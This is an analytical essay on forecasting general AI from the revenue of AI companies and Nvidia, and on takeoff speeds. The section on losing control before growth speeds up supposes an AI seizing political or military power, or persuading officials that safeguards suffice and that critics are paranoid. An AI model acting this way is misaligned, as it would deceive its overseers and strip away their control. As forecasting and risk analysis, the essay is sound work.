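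Anthropic's data are ambiguous in this way. The Next Web reports a run rate of $4 billion in July 2025 that had surpassed $9 billion by January 2026. From the end of July, the run rate grew 7-fold a year if it reached $9 billion at the end of December, but only 5-fold a year if it reached that level at the end of January. With the later date, the rise to $30 billion by the end of March took two months instead of three.

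Growth showed signs of slowing within 2026 even before the third-quarter accounts, according to You and Bye. The two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again. But the dates and amounts are so uncertain that You and Bye warn against taking these calculations literally. For example, an increase from $55 billion to $105 billion works out to 7-fold growth a year if it took four months, but only 4.7-fold if it took five.

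Run rates can also exaggerate a good month, as OpenAI's may have done after the launch of GPT-6. Quarterly accounts have fixed dates, but they make sudden changes look gradual. If a company's sales double overnight in the middle of a quarter and don't otherwise change, its accounts will show growth of 50% in that quarter and 33% in the next. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 may therefore have been more sudden than it looks in its accounts.

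## Can revenue growth tell us when general AI will arrive?

Forecasters have used AI revenue to predict general AI, or something close to it, as early as the end of 2026 and as late as the mid-2040s. Each forecast needs a revenue series (such as Nvidia's sales), a threshold that AI could reach only by doing a large share of human work, and a growth path from one to the other. The growth path matters most, because changing it can move the forecast from seven years to more than a century, even with the same starting point and threshold.

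### From revenue to a date

If annual revenue is now R and the threshold is R*, revenue has to double n = log₂(R*/R) times. At a constant growth rate, every doubling takes the same time D, so the wait is

T = n × D

But fast-growing industries usually slow down as they get bigger. If the growth rate falls by a fraction s with each doubling, each doubling takes q = 1/(1 − s) times as long as the one before, and the wait becomes

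T = D × (qⁿ − 1)/(q − 1)

Suppose revenue has to double seven times, which makes it 128 times as large, and the first doubling takes one year.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Length of the seventh doubling | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 7 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 10 years |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 15 years |
| 30% | 8.5 years | 26 years |
| 50% | 64 years | 127 years |

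The last row is linear growth, in which revenue rises by the same dollar amount every year. At $1 billion a year, revenue takes one year to double from $1 billion and 64 years to double from $64 billion.

A mistake in the threshold matters much less if growth is constant than if it slows. Setting the threshold twice as high adds one doubling, which takes one year if growth is constant and 12 years if growth falls by 30% with each doubling.

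### Nvidia and the $20 trillion threshold

In April 2025 Erdil applied this method to Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. He chose Nvidia because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs. He set the threshold at $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what AI would earn if it did all remote work. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $35.1 billion for the quarter to October 2024, an annual rate of $140 billion, which would have to double a little over seven times to reach the threshold.

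Erdil calculated that Nvidia would reach the threshold in seven to eight years at a constant growth rate. But he noticed that its annualised revenue had been growing linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace it would take about 250 years, which he considered far too pessimistic. He settled on a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by around 30% each time revenue doubles. His median estimate for the automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave it around a 30% chance of happening within ten.

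Erdil wrote that the 30% was not essential, because any slowdown would lead to a forecast of several decades. But the table above shows that his conclusion depends on a fairly strong slowdown. If growth falls by 10% with each doubling, the wait is about ten years, and it reaches 20 years only if growth falls by about a quarter each time.

He also checked the 20-year figure against computing power. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, spending $10 trillion a year in 20 years' time would buy about 10²⁶ operations per second, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹, so reaching 10²⁶ would take almost 15 doublings. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that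 pace, 15 doublings would take less than nine years. The check therefore supports the 20-year figure only if computing power grows more slowly, which is the assumption that produced the figure.

Nvidia has since published two more years of results. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The table compares Nvidia's revenue with the revenue expected on each path, starting from $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024.

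| Path | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | $70 billion | $140 billion |
| Doubling in the first year, then slowing by 30% per doubling | $70 billion | $117 billion |
| Linear, at the rate Erdil measured | $55 billion | $75 billion |
| Actual revenue | $57 billion | $115.8 billion |

Nvidia's revenue was close to the linear path after one year, but after two it was more than 50% above that path and almost exactly on the slowing one, which is Erdil's preferred forecast. However, Nvidia's growth rose from 62% in the first year to 103% in the second, whereas the forecast had it falling. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives revenue of $96.2 billion for the previous quarter, so sales rose by almost $20 billion in three months, about four times the linear rate. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter.

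At the past year's growth rate, Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion a year in early 2032. Erdil's constant-growth calculation 18 months earlier gave 2032 or 2033, so the estimate has hardly changed.

The $20 trillion threshold, however, is what customers would pay for AI's work, and Nvidia receives only the part spent on its chips. If that part were a third, AI would have automated remote work when Nvidia's revenue reached $6.7 trillion, about one and a half doublings sooner. On the other hand, Nvidia's customers buy chips for work they hope to sell later. If they expect to sell too much, Nvidia's revenue could fall for years while the use of AI keeps rising.

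### Greenblatt's $600 billion

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Erdil in 2025 with a calculation based on the revenue of AI companies rather than that of their chip supplier. He estimated that AI companies would earn about $20 billion that year, half of it in the United States, and that this revenue had been tripling every year. He assumed that AI adds ten dollars to GDP for every dollar these companies earn. For AI to account for a fifth of US GDP, or about $6 trillion, their US revenue would have to reach $600 billion a year, 60 times the 2025 figure of $10 billion. If revenue kept tripling every year, this would take a little under four years, until the first half of 2029.

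His threshold is a large economic effect rather than general AI, although he expected full automation of remote work at around the same time. He gave the whole path about a 35% chance of happening before 2030. He said it could be stopped by things such as a stall in AI progress, a shortage of investment, or the limits of chip production, which he thought would start to matter around 2029. He also thought that extrapolating revenue showed only that general AI could plausibly be less than four years away, and couldn't rule out that it was decades away.

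So far, revenue is ahead of his path, which triples from $20 billion to $60 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone will earn nearly $90 billion if their sales hold at the latest run rates for the rest of the year.

The assumption that GDP rises by ten times revenue has much less support. If half of that $90 billion comes from the United States, AI should be adding about $450 billion to US GDP in 2026, or 1.5%, compared with 0.3% in 2025. Productivity growth should then have been more than a percentage point higher than usual, but it was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, about average for the 2020s. One year of such noisy data can't rule out an effect of this size, but it shows no sign of one.

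The multiplier also depends on whether customers' spending is new, since money they move to AI from other software may add nothing to GDP. Greenblatt mentioned this problem and also considered multipliers of three and five. Because revenue was tripling every year, these lower multipliers would delay his date by only about a year. If AI adds one dollar to GDP for each dollar of revenue, the delay is about two years. These delays are short given how much AI's effect on the economy differs between the cases, and they assume that revenue keeps growing at the same rate.

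### Larsen's two premises

In 2026, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI scenario *AI 2027*, estimated when general AI will arrive from two premises. The first is that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to a run rate of about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at that rate. The second is that the leading AI company will have annual revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion when general AI arrives. Tenfold growth would take Anthropic to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so general AI should arrive between those dates.

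He used "general AI" to mean systems so important to AI research that removing them would slow the research more than removing the people. This definition is easier to meet than one that requires doing essentially all cognitive work. He was more confident in the second premise than in the first. He expected revenue growth to slow at some point, though he could imagine it continuing all the way.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is evidence against the first premise, but it doesn't refute it. Revenue grew by 47%, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, while tenfold annual growth requires 78% a quarter. Because the first half of the year was so strong, third-quarter revenue was still nearly 50% higher than if it had grown steadily at tenfold a year from the end of 2025. If revenue continues to grow by 47% a quarter, it will fall back to the tenfold path in the first quarter of 2027 and below it in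 the second. Quarterly growth had also dropped to 48% at the end of 2025, just before the two fastest quarters in Anthropic's accounts, so one slow quarter doesn't show that the trend has ended.

The table starts from Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026 and shows when that rate would reach the bottom, middle and top of Larsen's range.

| Growth from October 2026 | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
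|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | December 2026 | late 2027 | late 2028 |
| 4.7-fold a year | December 2026 | mid-2028 | late 2029 |
| Threefold a year | January 2027 | early 2029 | early 2031 |
| 4.7-fold at first, slowing by 30% per doubling | December 2026 | mid-2029 | 2038 |

Anthropic will probably reach $100 billion in annual revenue on time whatever happens to its growth. But that was always the weakest part of the forecast, because $100 billion is ordinary revenue for a very large company. Walmart's is about $700 billion a year and Toyota's about $330 billion. The slowdown matters for the rest of the range, where it could delay the last date by one year or by ten.

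The top of the range is also less secure than Larsen thought. He reasoned that if one company earned $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output, the whole AI industry would earn 50% to 100% of world output. This assumes that the leading company has only 10% to 20% of the market. According to an estimate cited by You and Bye, the generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic was earning around a third of that. If a company with that share earned $10 trillion, the industry would earn about $30 trillion, a little over a quarter of world output. At that level, AI would have changed the economy enormously, but people could still be doing most of the work.

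### Tying revenue to capability

Revenue forecasts usually treat growth as something that happens with the passage of time. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tied it to AI's abilities instead. The group measures these with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. So far, the revenue of the leading AI developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

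revenue ≈ current revenue × 10^(points gained/15)

The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, and as long as it keeps rising at that rate, the formula reproduces tenfold annual revenue growth. If building fewer new data centres slowed the rise to 7 points a year, the formula would forecast slower revenue growth. If AI sped up AI research, the index and forecast revenue would both grow faster.

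The group expects revenue growth to slow soon, and its median assumption is that revenue now grows 5-fold to 7-fold a year. At 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold for every 18 to 21 points.

The forecast is for an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This would fall well short of general AI. The forecasters have to guess how much revenue an automated coder corresponds to. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead suggested one possible sign, that AI for coding would soon earn more than all software engineers combined. If the guess is $1 trillion a year, revenue growing 5-fold to 7-fold a year from Anthropic's $81 billion would reach that level in the first half of 2028, or in the second half of 2029 if AI progress ran at half speed.

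The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its formula leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as higher profit margins and a larger share of computers serving customers. Revenue also might not keep rising exponentially with the index. The group gives most weight to a different method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. A third method uses the length of the tasks AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, took this as a reason for more confidence.

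The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Each method estimates how capable an automated coder must be, and then the same model forecasts when AI will be that capable. If the model is too optimistic about the growth of computing, all three dates will be too early. The forecasters also chose the thresholds themselves. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but that their existing views may have influenced them anyway.

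Readers of the AI Futures Project's post raised other doubts. If several companies have equally good models, competition could hold revenue down while capability keeps rising, and the method would give a date that is too late. Revenue could also rise without any gain in capability, because more firms adopt existing models or because suppliers lend customers the money to buy. The method would then give a date that is too early.

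### The growing puppy

One critic compared Larsen's argument to a forecast that a puppy will soon be bigger than a house because it has doubled in size in a few weeks. Since only a mutant could grow that big, the forecaster concludes that the puppy must be a mutant.

If Anthropic can earn $10 trillion a year only by building general AI, then the chance that it earns that much by the end of 2028 can't be higher than the chance that general AI exists by then. The revenue trend is therefore not separate evidence about when general AI will arrive. Someone who thinks general AI is 20 years away will expect the trend to break, and showing them where it would lead if it continued gives them no reason to change their mind.

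Defenders reply that the comparison is unfair because we know how big dogs get. Thousands of generations of puppies have stopped growing at about the same size, but nobody has seen a mature AI industry. AI could in principle do everything people do, so there is no obvious limit to its size short of the whole economy. This is a good reason not to be sure that growth will stop, but it isn't a reason to think growth will continue for any particular length of time. AI companies also resemble other young companies in many ways, so the two are more comparable than puppies and houses.

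A better reply is that past growth can be evidence even if the extrapolation isn't. What matters is how much more likely this growth would be if general AI were near. Suppose someone gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. They think there was a 30% chance of seeing growth like Anthropic's if it is that close, and a 5% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the growth should raise their estimate to

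(0.10 × 0.30)/(0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 40%

If they instead think a very good coding tool's revenue could easily have grown this fast even if general AI is still decades away, and put the second chance at 20%, their estimate rises only to 14%. This version of the argument isn't circular, but it depends on a judgement about how much ordinary software can earn, which the revenue figures can't settle.

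You and Bye avoid the circular reasoning in another way. They calculate that if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic triples every year, it will match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but conclude that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy, and that each further year of tripling makes the second outcome more likely.

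### Does growth have to slow?

Almost every fast-growing company has slowed down, as did the internet industry after 2000. Among fast-growing software companies with revenue above $50 million, growth rates tended to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubled, according to data from the investment firm ICONIQ (quoted by Josh You of Epoch AI in a reply to Schubert's 2026 essay, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*). Erdil's figure of 30% is slightly more optimistic. If the growth rate halves with each doubling, revenue grows linearly.

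OpenAI and Anthropic have not followed the pattern of growth falling by a third each time revenue doubles. At the start of 2024, their combined annualized revenue was $2.1 billion and tripling every year. It has since doubled almost six times. Under the pattern, it would now be growing about 20% a year, but in the third quarter of 2026 each company's revenue grew by nearly 50% in three months.

For AI to remain a small part of the economy for decades, revenue growth would have to slow dramatically, and Schubert argues that people who expect this should now have to explain why. He considers revenue the most direct evidence because it requires no theory about how brains compare with computers. He thinks warnings of a bubble apply better to share prices and investment than to customer spending, because people who use AI every day are unlikely to be wrong about whether it helps them.

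Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, objected that a trend needs a cause to continue. Extrapolating from a car's acceleration would predict that it eventually exceeds the speed of light. Revenue growth so far fits a future with general AI, but it also fits an investment bubble or a set of useful tools that never become general. To decide between them, we would have to know what the technology will be able to do, which is what we were trying to forecast from revenue.

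You and Bye offer a partial answer by separating two causes of growth. *Diffusion* means that more people start using existing AI, and it runs out after a few years, once most of the likely customers have it. *Progress* means that AI learns to do new things, and it can bring in new spending for as long as it continues. If each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption, revenue growth doesn't have to slow the way it did for companies that sold essentially one product. But if the recent growth came mostly from programmers taking up coding agents, it could fade quickly once most programmers use them. Nobody has yet measured how much of the growth came from each cause.

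Investors seem to expect revenue growth to slow. Anthropic was valued at a little over $2 trillion when it went public. Investors who were certain that its revenue would reach Larsen's upper figure of $10 trillion a year by the end of 2028, and who wanted a return of 25% a year until then, should have been willing to pay about $6.4 trillion, even if they thought the company would then be worth only one year's revenue. On these cautious assumptions, the valuation implies at most about a one-in-three chance of reaching Larsen's figure. Investors can be wrong, and in late 2025 Anthropic itself expected less than a third of the run rate it reached a year later.

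### Which series to extrapolate

Epoch AI estimates from past data that OpenAI's revenue run rate has grown 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, with a 90% interval of 8-fold to 12-fold for Anthropic. The interval reflects only the scatter in past data, not the chance that growth will change, and Epoch AI warns that growth this fast often slows. The table shows when different series would reach Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion a year.

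| Series | Latest annual rate | Growth per year | Date at constant growth | Date if growth slows by 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 10-fold | early 2029 | 2038 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $131 billion | 4.7-fold | early 2030 | 2039 |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 3.4-fold | late 2031 | 2054 |
| Nvidia | $463 billion | 2-fold | early 2032 | 2040 |

At constant growth, the choice of revenue series matters less than the difference in growth rates suggests. Anthropic's revenue doubles about three times as often as Nvidia's but has much further to grow, so the dates projected from them are only three years apart. Accounting for the slowdown in growth moves every date by at least eight years.

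The single-company rows use a threshold meant for the whole industry, so one company would cross it too late. Anthropic's growth may also overstate the industry's, because some of its customers may have come from competitors. The combined series largely avoids this overstatement. Industry-wide forecasts have so far been too low. Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, from 2025, projected that threefold growth would bring the labs' revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. At threefold growth, the combined run rate will pass $200 billion in the spring of 2027.

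### Earning more from each computer

An AI company can't sell more than its computers can produce. Its growth therefore has two parts:

growth in revenue = growth in computing × growth in revenue per unit of computing

Erdil estimated in 2025 that the AI industry was earning about $10,000 a year for each H100 (a common Nvidia chip) worth of computing power, which is close to world output per person. He found that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though models had become far more capable, so all of the growth in revenue had come from adding chips. He saw no reason to expect a large increase before AI automates much of the economy, and thought the figure could fall by 2030. If it stays at $10,000, earning $20 trillion a year would require the equivalent of two billion H100s, compared with the few million that existed when he wrote.

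Anthropic's accounts no longer match this description. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was 12.3 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing was 4.8 times as high, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Revenue per dollar of computing rose from about $0.67 to $1.71. Revenue per chip may have risen more, because Anthropic paid extra for $5 billion of short-term capacity.

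This makes continued tenfold growth less likely. Suppose Anthropic's computing triples in each of the next two years. For revenue to grow tenfold in each of those years, the company would have to earn 11 times as much from each dollar of computing, or about $19. Computing would then cost only 5% of revenue, and a competitor with a similar model could charge half the price and still make a very large profit.

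An AI company can earn more from each computer without overcharging in three ways. First, it can use more of its computers to serve customers and fewer to train new models. If 40% serve customers now, moving all the rest would raise revenue 2.5-fold, but only once, and the company would stop improving its product. Second, it can make its models more efficient, although competition tends to turn those savings into lower prices for customers. Third, its models can do more valuable work. An hour of computing that finds a serious flaw in a bank's software is worth much more than one that drafts emails, so more capable AI could make rapid growth last. If none of this happens, revenue can grow only as fast as computing capacity. At threefold a year, Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in 2031 rather than 2028.

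### High revenue without general AI

Even if revenue reaches one of these thresholds, the AI that generates it may not be general. The world spends trillions of dollars a year on engineering, medical and legal advice. A company whose AI was excellent at this work and poor at everything else could capture much of that spending, particularly if it had few competitors and could charge close to what human experts had charged.

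Some of that revenue would come from existing budgets rather than new output. Walmart is large mainly because it sells people things they would otherwise have bought in other shops. If firms likewise shift their current spending on software and outside consultants to AI companies, those companies' revenue could pass $1 trillion without much change in what the economy produces or in who does most of the work.

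This becomes more likely over time. You and Bye estimate that if the two companies' combined revenue exceeds $300 billion in 2027 and AI then stops improving, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as more people adopt it. Some defenders of Larsen's argument accept that an AI only somewhat better than today's might earn $10 trillion after a decade of spreading through the economy. They reply that it couldn't do so by 2029, because firms would not have had time to build products around it and reorganise their work. An AI that can simply take over a professional's job needs much less of this preparation. How fast revenue grows may therefore be better evidence of how general AI has become than how large revenue is. We can infer less from low revenue, since a company could build general AI before selling much of it.

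## Could general AI arrive before large economic gains?

General AI could arrive before AI has noticeably raised economic growth, because companies may build better AI faster than the rest of the economy can put it to use. Large revenue has already come first, since OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $131 billion in late 2026. Some people expect less capable AI to transform the economy before general AI arrives, while others think general AI could come when growth still looks normal.

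### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted in 2018 that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. He called this pattern a slow *takeoff*, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from moderate economic importance to far exceeding human work. The name is confusing because AI changes the economy earlier, relative to general AI, in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be quick by that older standard.

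Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will be nearly as useful. Because useful AI is profitable, companies will build it as soon as they can. If one system could make the economy grow by 100% a year, a weaker one should have brought growth of perhaps 50% a few years earlier.

Whether the four-year doubling comes first also depends on how fast AI's output grows. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that it is hard to draw a plausible path on which AI shows up in GDP well before it becomes superintelligent. A reply gives the arithmetic for an economy where AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles in one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI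 output goes from about 1% to 100% of human output, which is just enough to double the total with ordinary growth added.

If AI output instead grows k-fold a year, the one-year doubling begins when it reaches 1/(k − 2) of human output.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins, relative to human output | Four-year doubling first? |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 100% | Yes, narrowly |
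| 4-fold | 50% | No |
| 4.7-fold | 37% | No |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | No |

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has recently grown about 4.7-fold a year. If AI output kept growing at that pace, Christiano's prediction would fail even without any sudden progress in AI. For the prediction to hold, growth would have to slow to about threefold a year.

National statistics for 2026 can't settle the question, because on either view AI would barely affect growth yet. The two companies' run rate is a little over 0.1% of world output. If AI output is about that large and triples every year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, about 2 in the third and more than 5 in the fourth.

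Past accelerations in growth were mostly gentle. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) divides each doubling time of world output by the next one, and counts a ratio of 2 or less as slow and 4 or more as fast. All ratios since 1913 were below 2, and those from 1100 to 1913 were between 2 and 3. The ratio may have exceeded 4 around the start of farming. For AI, Davidson's best guess includes a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and he puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

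### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he expected the world economy to keep growing at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

He thinks regulation and slow institutions hold back most of the economy, so better technology changes little. For example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but a company then needs years to get permission to sell it. Christiano replied that some countries would probably let AI build factories, robots and solar panels even if others didn't. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* takes a position between them. It argues that GDP is the wrong measure because, if governments keep AI out of housing and medicine, AI could still do a great deal of other work without making everybody rich.

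Yudkowsky also expects abrupt gains in ability. AI that improves AI might have a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes 0.999 others to split on average and grows if it causes 1.001. He also points out that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans can build a nuclear reactor. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas companies do select AI for that, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky counters that the human brain still shows that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of new abilities.

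Finally, he argues that important inventions often come from places where few people are investing, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. The first general AI might then have no close predecessor that earned a trillion dollars. Christiano thinks this becomes unlikely once an industry has spent enormous sums seeking improvements. He attributes the sudden success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He also argues that if a world-ending AI could come from nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too.

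Christiano's confidence is limited. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Events since 2021 fit Christiano's account better, but not perfectly. He expected AI coding tools to start at less than $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. They have grown much faster, but they did become valuable long before general AI. He also expected trillions of dollars of AI investment before the most dangerous systems, which Yudkowsky said his model almost ruled out. Nvidia's sales alone now run at $463 billion a year.

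One defender of slow takeoff has tried to estimate how much such evidence should count, assuming that a fast takeoff could begin at any level of AI revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with every tenfold step equally likely. Revenue of $131 billion is 69% of the way through that range, measured in tenfold steps, so 31% of the fast-takeoff possibilities remain. Someone who started with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff should lower it to about 14%.

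Critics object that the fast-takeoff view doesn't predict how much revenue AI will earn before general AI arrives. Someone who thinks general AI will need a different design from today's language models can accept any amount of revenue from language models without changing their mind. This objection is fair, but it becomes harder to defend as the same models take over more kinds of work.

Early dates for general AI are hard to reconcile with Christiano's prediction that world output will double over four years before it doubles in a single year. If world growth jumped to 19% a year in January 2027, the four-year doubling would finish at the end of 2030. So anyone who expects general AI to double world output in a single year before then probably doesn't expect a four-year doubling first. Christiano has treated the lack of economic acceleration as a reason to doubt the early dates, while Daniel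 Kokotajlo mostly treats it as a reason to doubt a slow takeoff.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. He is concerned with the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and a loss of control, but these might require different abilities and take different amounts of time, so we have no strong reason to expect them at the same time.

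He gives several reasons why humans could lose control to AI before it produces large economic gains. To replace millions of workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might find a system that costs $1 million a day worth buying as a strategist. Faster growth also requires new products and factories, which take years to build, while a political or military takeover might take less time. An AI might not have to take over a government if it could persuade officials that existing safeguards work and that the people asking for better ones are paranoid. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would add little to economic output.

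Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison. Silver shipments and trading company profits would have revealed Europe's growing power long before 1850, so the comparison supports his case against GDP as a measure better than it supports the idea that a loss of control could come without economic warning.

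One reply, based on Christiano's reasoning, is that an AI able to steer a government would also be very good at advertising, lobbying and negotiation, and companies would pay well for weaker versions of it. Its abilities should therefore raise some company's revenue even if world output hardly changed. This reply fails if the developer keeps the system to itself, or if the dangerous version follows soon after the weaker ones. Kokotajlo's claim is modest in any case, since he accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up.

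### From 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson's model is meant to estimate how much time would pass between useful AI and general AI. It measures AI's ability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate, weighting each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. If people earned 1% of all pay by proofreading, proofreading counts as 1%. AI counts as able to automate a task if companies could profitably switch to AI within a year of making it a priority and there are enough computers to replace everyone who does the task.

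The model starts when AI can automate 20% of tasks and asks how much more training compute (the computation used to train a model) it needs to automate all of them. Better algorithms count as extra compute, so an algorithm that is twice as efficient counts the same as twice as many chips. The time between 20% and 100% is the size of this gap divided by the speed of progress, with both on a logarithmic scale. Davidson has given these estimates:

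| | Aggressive | Median | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training compute needed | 10-fold | about 3,000-fold | 100-million-fold |
| Growth in training compute per year | 100-fold | 20-fold | 3-fold |
| Time from 20% to 100% | 6 months | 3 years | 16 years |

The median speed is not far above the recent trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year since 2010 and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year. The combined growth is 12-fold to 15-fold a year, which would close a 3,000-fold gap in about three years. But spending on chips can't keep rising at its recent rate indefinitely, so AI may have to speed up its own development just to maintain the pace.

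Suppose that chips and algorithms each make training compute grow about 3.2-fold a year, or 10-fold together. Without help from AI, closing the gap takes 3.5 years. If AI does a share f of the work of improving algorithms almost instantly, researchers can spend all their time on the rest, and algorithms improve 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

| Share of algorithm research that AI does | Speed of algorithm research | Growth in training compute per year |
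|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10-fold |
| 20% | 1.25 | 13-fold |
| 50% | 2 | 32-fold |
| 80% | 5 | 1,000-fold |

If this share rises steadily from 20% to 100% as AI crosses the gap, the crossing takes 1.9 years instead of 3.5. The first half takes about 16 months and the second half less than seven. The example is too optimistic because it assumes that new ideas don't get harder to find and that researchers never have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

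With a crossing this short, general AI could arrive before large economic gains, even without a sudden jump in ability. If companies need five years to adopt AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and general AI arrives three years after that AI becomes available, they will still be reorganising when it does. Davidson therefore emphasises measures of ability over GDP, which he thinks may not reflect AI's effects until long after dangerous abilities appear.

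### Tasks that stay hard

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) why automating most tasks might not bring explosive growth. If an economy needs many different tasks and can't easily replace one with another, the tasks that are hard to improve limit its growth. For example, machines made food so much cheaper that it now takes a small share of spending in rich countries, so further improvements in farming add little to their growth.

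Suppose that half of all costs are for tasks AI can do, and the other half are for tasks that never improve. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output is 1/(0.5/A + 0.5), where A is productivity in the AI tasks. If A grows tenfold every year:

| Year | Productivity in AI tasks | Total output | Growth in output | AI tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | | 50% |
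| 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 82% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.98 | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 1% | 0.1% |

AI improves just as fast in the third year as in the first, but the economy hardly grows, and output can never more than double.

People usually use this argument to dispute explosive growth, but it also makes growth a poor guide to how close general AI is. In the third year, AI is still improving tenfold while growth has almost stopped. If AI then learned to do the remaining tasks, the limit would disappear. Christiano doubts that automating the last tasks would cause a sudden jump, because he expects people to be adding only a little by then.

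General AI removes the cognitive bottlenecks by definition, but building a house would still take materials and machines. In Davidson's model, even unlimited cognitive work raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and the amount of physical equipment stay fixed. That would still be an enormous increase, equal to growth of about 15% a year for ten years. Physical bottlenecks limit how far output can rise after general AI, but they don't explain why AI's effect on output would be small before it.

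### AI that laboratories use themselves

When Anthropic uses Claude to develop the next Claude, it makes no sale, so its revenue doesn't rise. GDP also excludes most of the benefit at first, because statisticians value a company's own research at what it cost. If a laboratory spends $1 billion on research and AI makes that research three times as productive, the national accounts still record $1 billion.

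Using AI internally can reduce revenue, because a laboratory short of chips has to divert them from serving customers. AI progress could therefore speed up while revenue growth slows, and a forecast based on revenue would give a later date for general AI even though it was getting closer.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, so it needs an independent check. The estimate also doesn't show how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

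Other measures have risen even more steeply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, as the gap between code and finished software at other companies shows. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

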